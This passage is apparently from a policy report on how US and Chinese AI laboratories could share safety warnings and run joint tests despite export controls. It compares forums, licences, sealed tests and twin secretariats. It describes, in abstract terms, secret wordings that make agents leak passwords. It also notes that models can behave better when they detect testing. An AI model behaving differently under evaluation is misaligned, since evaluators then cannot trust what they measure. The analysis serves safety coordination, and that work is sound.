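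Chinese companies have a reason to be cautious. In November 2021 an Alibaba engineer reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library, to the American foundation that maintains it. This is normal practice among security researchers. The following month Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told it about the flaw.

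### The fifteen routes

The table gives the likely result of each exchange by each route. "Case" means the main point rests on something that happened, though never with this exact exchange. "Inference" means it rests on legal texts or on reasoning from how such intermediaries work.

| Route | Bare warning | Test method meant for publication | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber programme | Lawful but slow, taking days or weeks. Member companies see it, and sponsors can stop it. (Inference) | Works within months, through workshops. Sponsors influence what gets taught. (Case: aviation) | No. The chamber has no laboratory and cannot grant a licence. (Inference) |
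| Standards body | Takes minutes on an open mailing list, where attackers can read it too. (Inference) | Works. Everyone sees it and other members can block it. A draft takes weeks and a full standard takes years. (Case: 3GPP and ISO) | Perhaps in part, as a private check against a published standard. BIS could stop it. (Inference) |
| Members-only incident forum | Takes hours, and only members see it. Export controls can drive out a listed member. (Case: FIRST) | Members can comment within days, but sharing the draft is lawful only if they intend to publish. (Inference) | No, unless Washington licenses it and Beijing agrees. (Inference) |
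| Host state | Takes a day or more. The host reads it, and either rival can forbid its own laboratory to send it. (Inference) | Works within months, and everyone sees the result. (Case: Singapore's principles for agents) | Takes many months. Both rivals have to give permission and either can withdraw it. (Inference) |
| Official channel | Takes hours if someone answers. Both governments see it, and either can keep it from its laboratories. (Case: earlier hotlines) | Planned, at the pace of official meetings. (Inference) | Possible, because these are the governments that grant permission. Could take years. (Inference) |

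A members-only forum is the obvious place to send the warning, because the engineers who receive it can start checking their own agents the same afternoon. But FIRST had to suspend Huawei, and the American plans for AI would make this kind of exclusion worse. The US government's AI Action Plan proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, for sharing information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that the plan left out the companies that develop the most advanced models, and recommends a centre that connects those companies with data centre operators and national security agencies. That would help the American laboratory, but a Chinese one would hardly report its failures to a body that includes American intelligence. Each country is therefore likely to end up with its own forum, and the warning would still need a way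 to get from one to the other.

The official channel could provide one. It has the clearest legal basis, since each government can approve its own disclosures. But the warning must pass through both governments before it reaches the other laboratory. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development on 12 November.

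The channel may also have been designed for a different kind of emergency. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Wang recounts a CNN report of exactly such a misunderstanding in the spring of 2026. An American military analyst's chatbot wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. (Neither government has linked the episode to the channel.)

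Leaked passwords are less clearly a serious national security threat. Wang wrote in September that the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as one, and that China did not want one side to define it alone. Under a high threshold, the hypothetical failure might not qualify until someone had used it in an attack, when a warning would be much less useful.

The test method is the easiest to pass through an intermediary because anyone may see it, and a listed company's engineers can help write it. A public draft would be ready much sooner than a finished ISO standard, but the laboratories should fix their products before publishing the draft. A good test method is useful for the next model but does not replace the warning about the current one.

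The entry for a joint test through a standards body depends on a practice called a "plugfest". A commenter told BIS that at these events competing manufacturers meet privately to connect unreleased products, often without knowing whose product is whose. They usually exchange only the details needed to find out why two products don't work together. BIS agreed with most of the comments in that group but did not discuss plugfests by name. The exemption covers checks against a published standard.

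If the test method became a published standard, the two laboratories could perhaps check their unreleased models against it in private. But the exemption would cover only low-control technology. Hundreds of working ways to steal passwords, which are the main reason for a joint test, might not qualify, and the laboratories would then have to leave them out.

A host state can provide a building and staff for the full joint test, but it cannot provide the permissions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says an American-led project on advanced AI is unlikely to admit adversaries, because the models may be strategically important and carry serious security risks. Moving the test to Singapore does not change that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the two governments begin by exchanging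 information about the purpose and capabilities of each system. They would try verification between themselves before extending it to other countries. A joint test would come well after the first step in that sequence.

The two laboratories may also want the joint test for different lengths of time. If the Chinese laboratory lets people download its new model for free, the American one can try its wordings on the model the same day without asking anyone, so it then has much less to gain from a joint test. The Chinese laboratory still has a lot to gain, because it cannot do the same to a closed American model that is not sold in China.

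### A standing licence for safety exchanges

BIS could issue a licence that lets Americans send safety information to listed laboratories without applying each time. It did this on a small scale in May 2019, when its temporary licence for Huawei, which covered 5G standards, also let Americans tell Huawei about security flaws in equipment that Huawei owned or controlled. BIS kept renewing the licence until it lapsed in August 2020, then made a version of the clause on security flaws permanent.

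That clause was in force when FIRST suspended Huawei. It did not solve the forum's problem, presumably because FIRST's members share news about everybody's products. A useful licence for AI would have to cover failures in any developer's models, attacks in progress, and the technical detail a recipient needs to make a repair.

According to the text BIS published in 2024, ordinary licence exceptions do not apply to a listed organisation unless its own entry on the list allows them. To exempt safety exchanges with these organisations, BIS would have to amend hundreds of entries or take such exchanges out of the regulations altogether, as it did with standards work.

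Critics of such a licence would point out that, under the Chinese reporting rules, a flaw an American sends to a Chinese laboratory could reach the ministry within two days. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that these rules were helping Chinese state hackers collect unknown flaws. If so, the licence could help an attacker exploit an American model that was still on sale. BIS could limit the licence to warnings without technical details until the sender had a fix, but the recipient would then have to find the failure on its own.

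### Tests where the model sits

The laboratories could also leave each model on its developer's computers and share only the results. For the invented failure, the test might go like this:

1. Each laboratory publishes a digital fingerprint of its model, so that it cannot swap in another version later without detection.
2. Each sends the other half of the secret wordings in encrypted form.
3. The wordings run inside a protected part of the computer whose contents the owner cannot read.
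4. Only totals come out, such as how many wordings made the agent leak its password.

Bucknall and colleagues mention, in one sentence, early demonstrations of test environments that keep the questions private. There is no public sign that an American and a Chinese laboratory have tried one. The best precedent is from nuclear arms control. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists went to each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion with their own instruments. A model is harder to test reliably than an explosion because it can behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

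Outsiders would find a sealed result hard to believe. Bengio and colleagues write that an agent's score may depend substantially on its tools, its memory and how the testers try to draw out its abilities, so they want reports to describe all of these. A developer would want to hide these details from a competitor. A developer could also submit a safer model than the one it plans to sell, and the fingerprint would reveal the switch only if someone could later compare it with the model sold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests remote monitoring with zero-knowledge methods, which prove a statement without revealing the evidence behind it. These methods could show that the totals were right for the model the developer submitted, but not that this was the model it planned to sell.

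The protected computer would also need chips that both laboratories trust. Nvidia's recent chips can shield a calculation from the machine's owner, but the Chinese laboratory would worry about trusting an American chip with an unreleased model, and the American laboratory would worry about sending its secret wordings to a Chinese chip. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that Chinese companies have ordered few of the most advanced Nvidia chips available to them while they build up their own industry, so the two sides' hardware is likely to have less in common each year.

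### Twin secretariats

An incident forum could have two offices, one in the United States and one in Beijing. The American office would collect warnings from American laboratories, remove anything that export controls forbid it to share, and send the rest to the Beijing office, which would do the same with warnings from Chinese laboratories. Each laboratory would deal only with people under its own country's law, and a new listing would not force the forum to expel anyone.

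The closest example in AI safety is the secretariat behind the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Four of its seven members came from Singapore's IMDA, two from Concordia AI in Beijing and one from the Future of Life Institute in the United States. They organised a meeting and a report, neither of which involved secret information. Because Singapore's staff were in the majority, the arrangement was closer to a host assisted by two other organisations than to an equal partnership.

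Governments have more experience with twins. Since 1988 the United States and Russia (at first the Soviet Union) have each run a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, staffed around the clock, to send the other notices about missiles and other weapons. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and stopped sending the notices it required. Russia said it would keep announcing launches of long-range ballistic missiles under an older agreement, so the link stayed in use but carried fewer notices.

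Having two offices would give each government a way to interfere. Officials in Beijing could order the Chinese office to hand over its files or stop answering, and Washington could treat any message between the offices as an export. Removing forbidden details also takes time and lawyers, which is a problem in an emergency. Laboratories would probably send only what they were willing to let both governments read. The warning about leaked passwords could qualify, since it contains no working attack.
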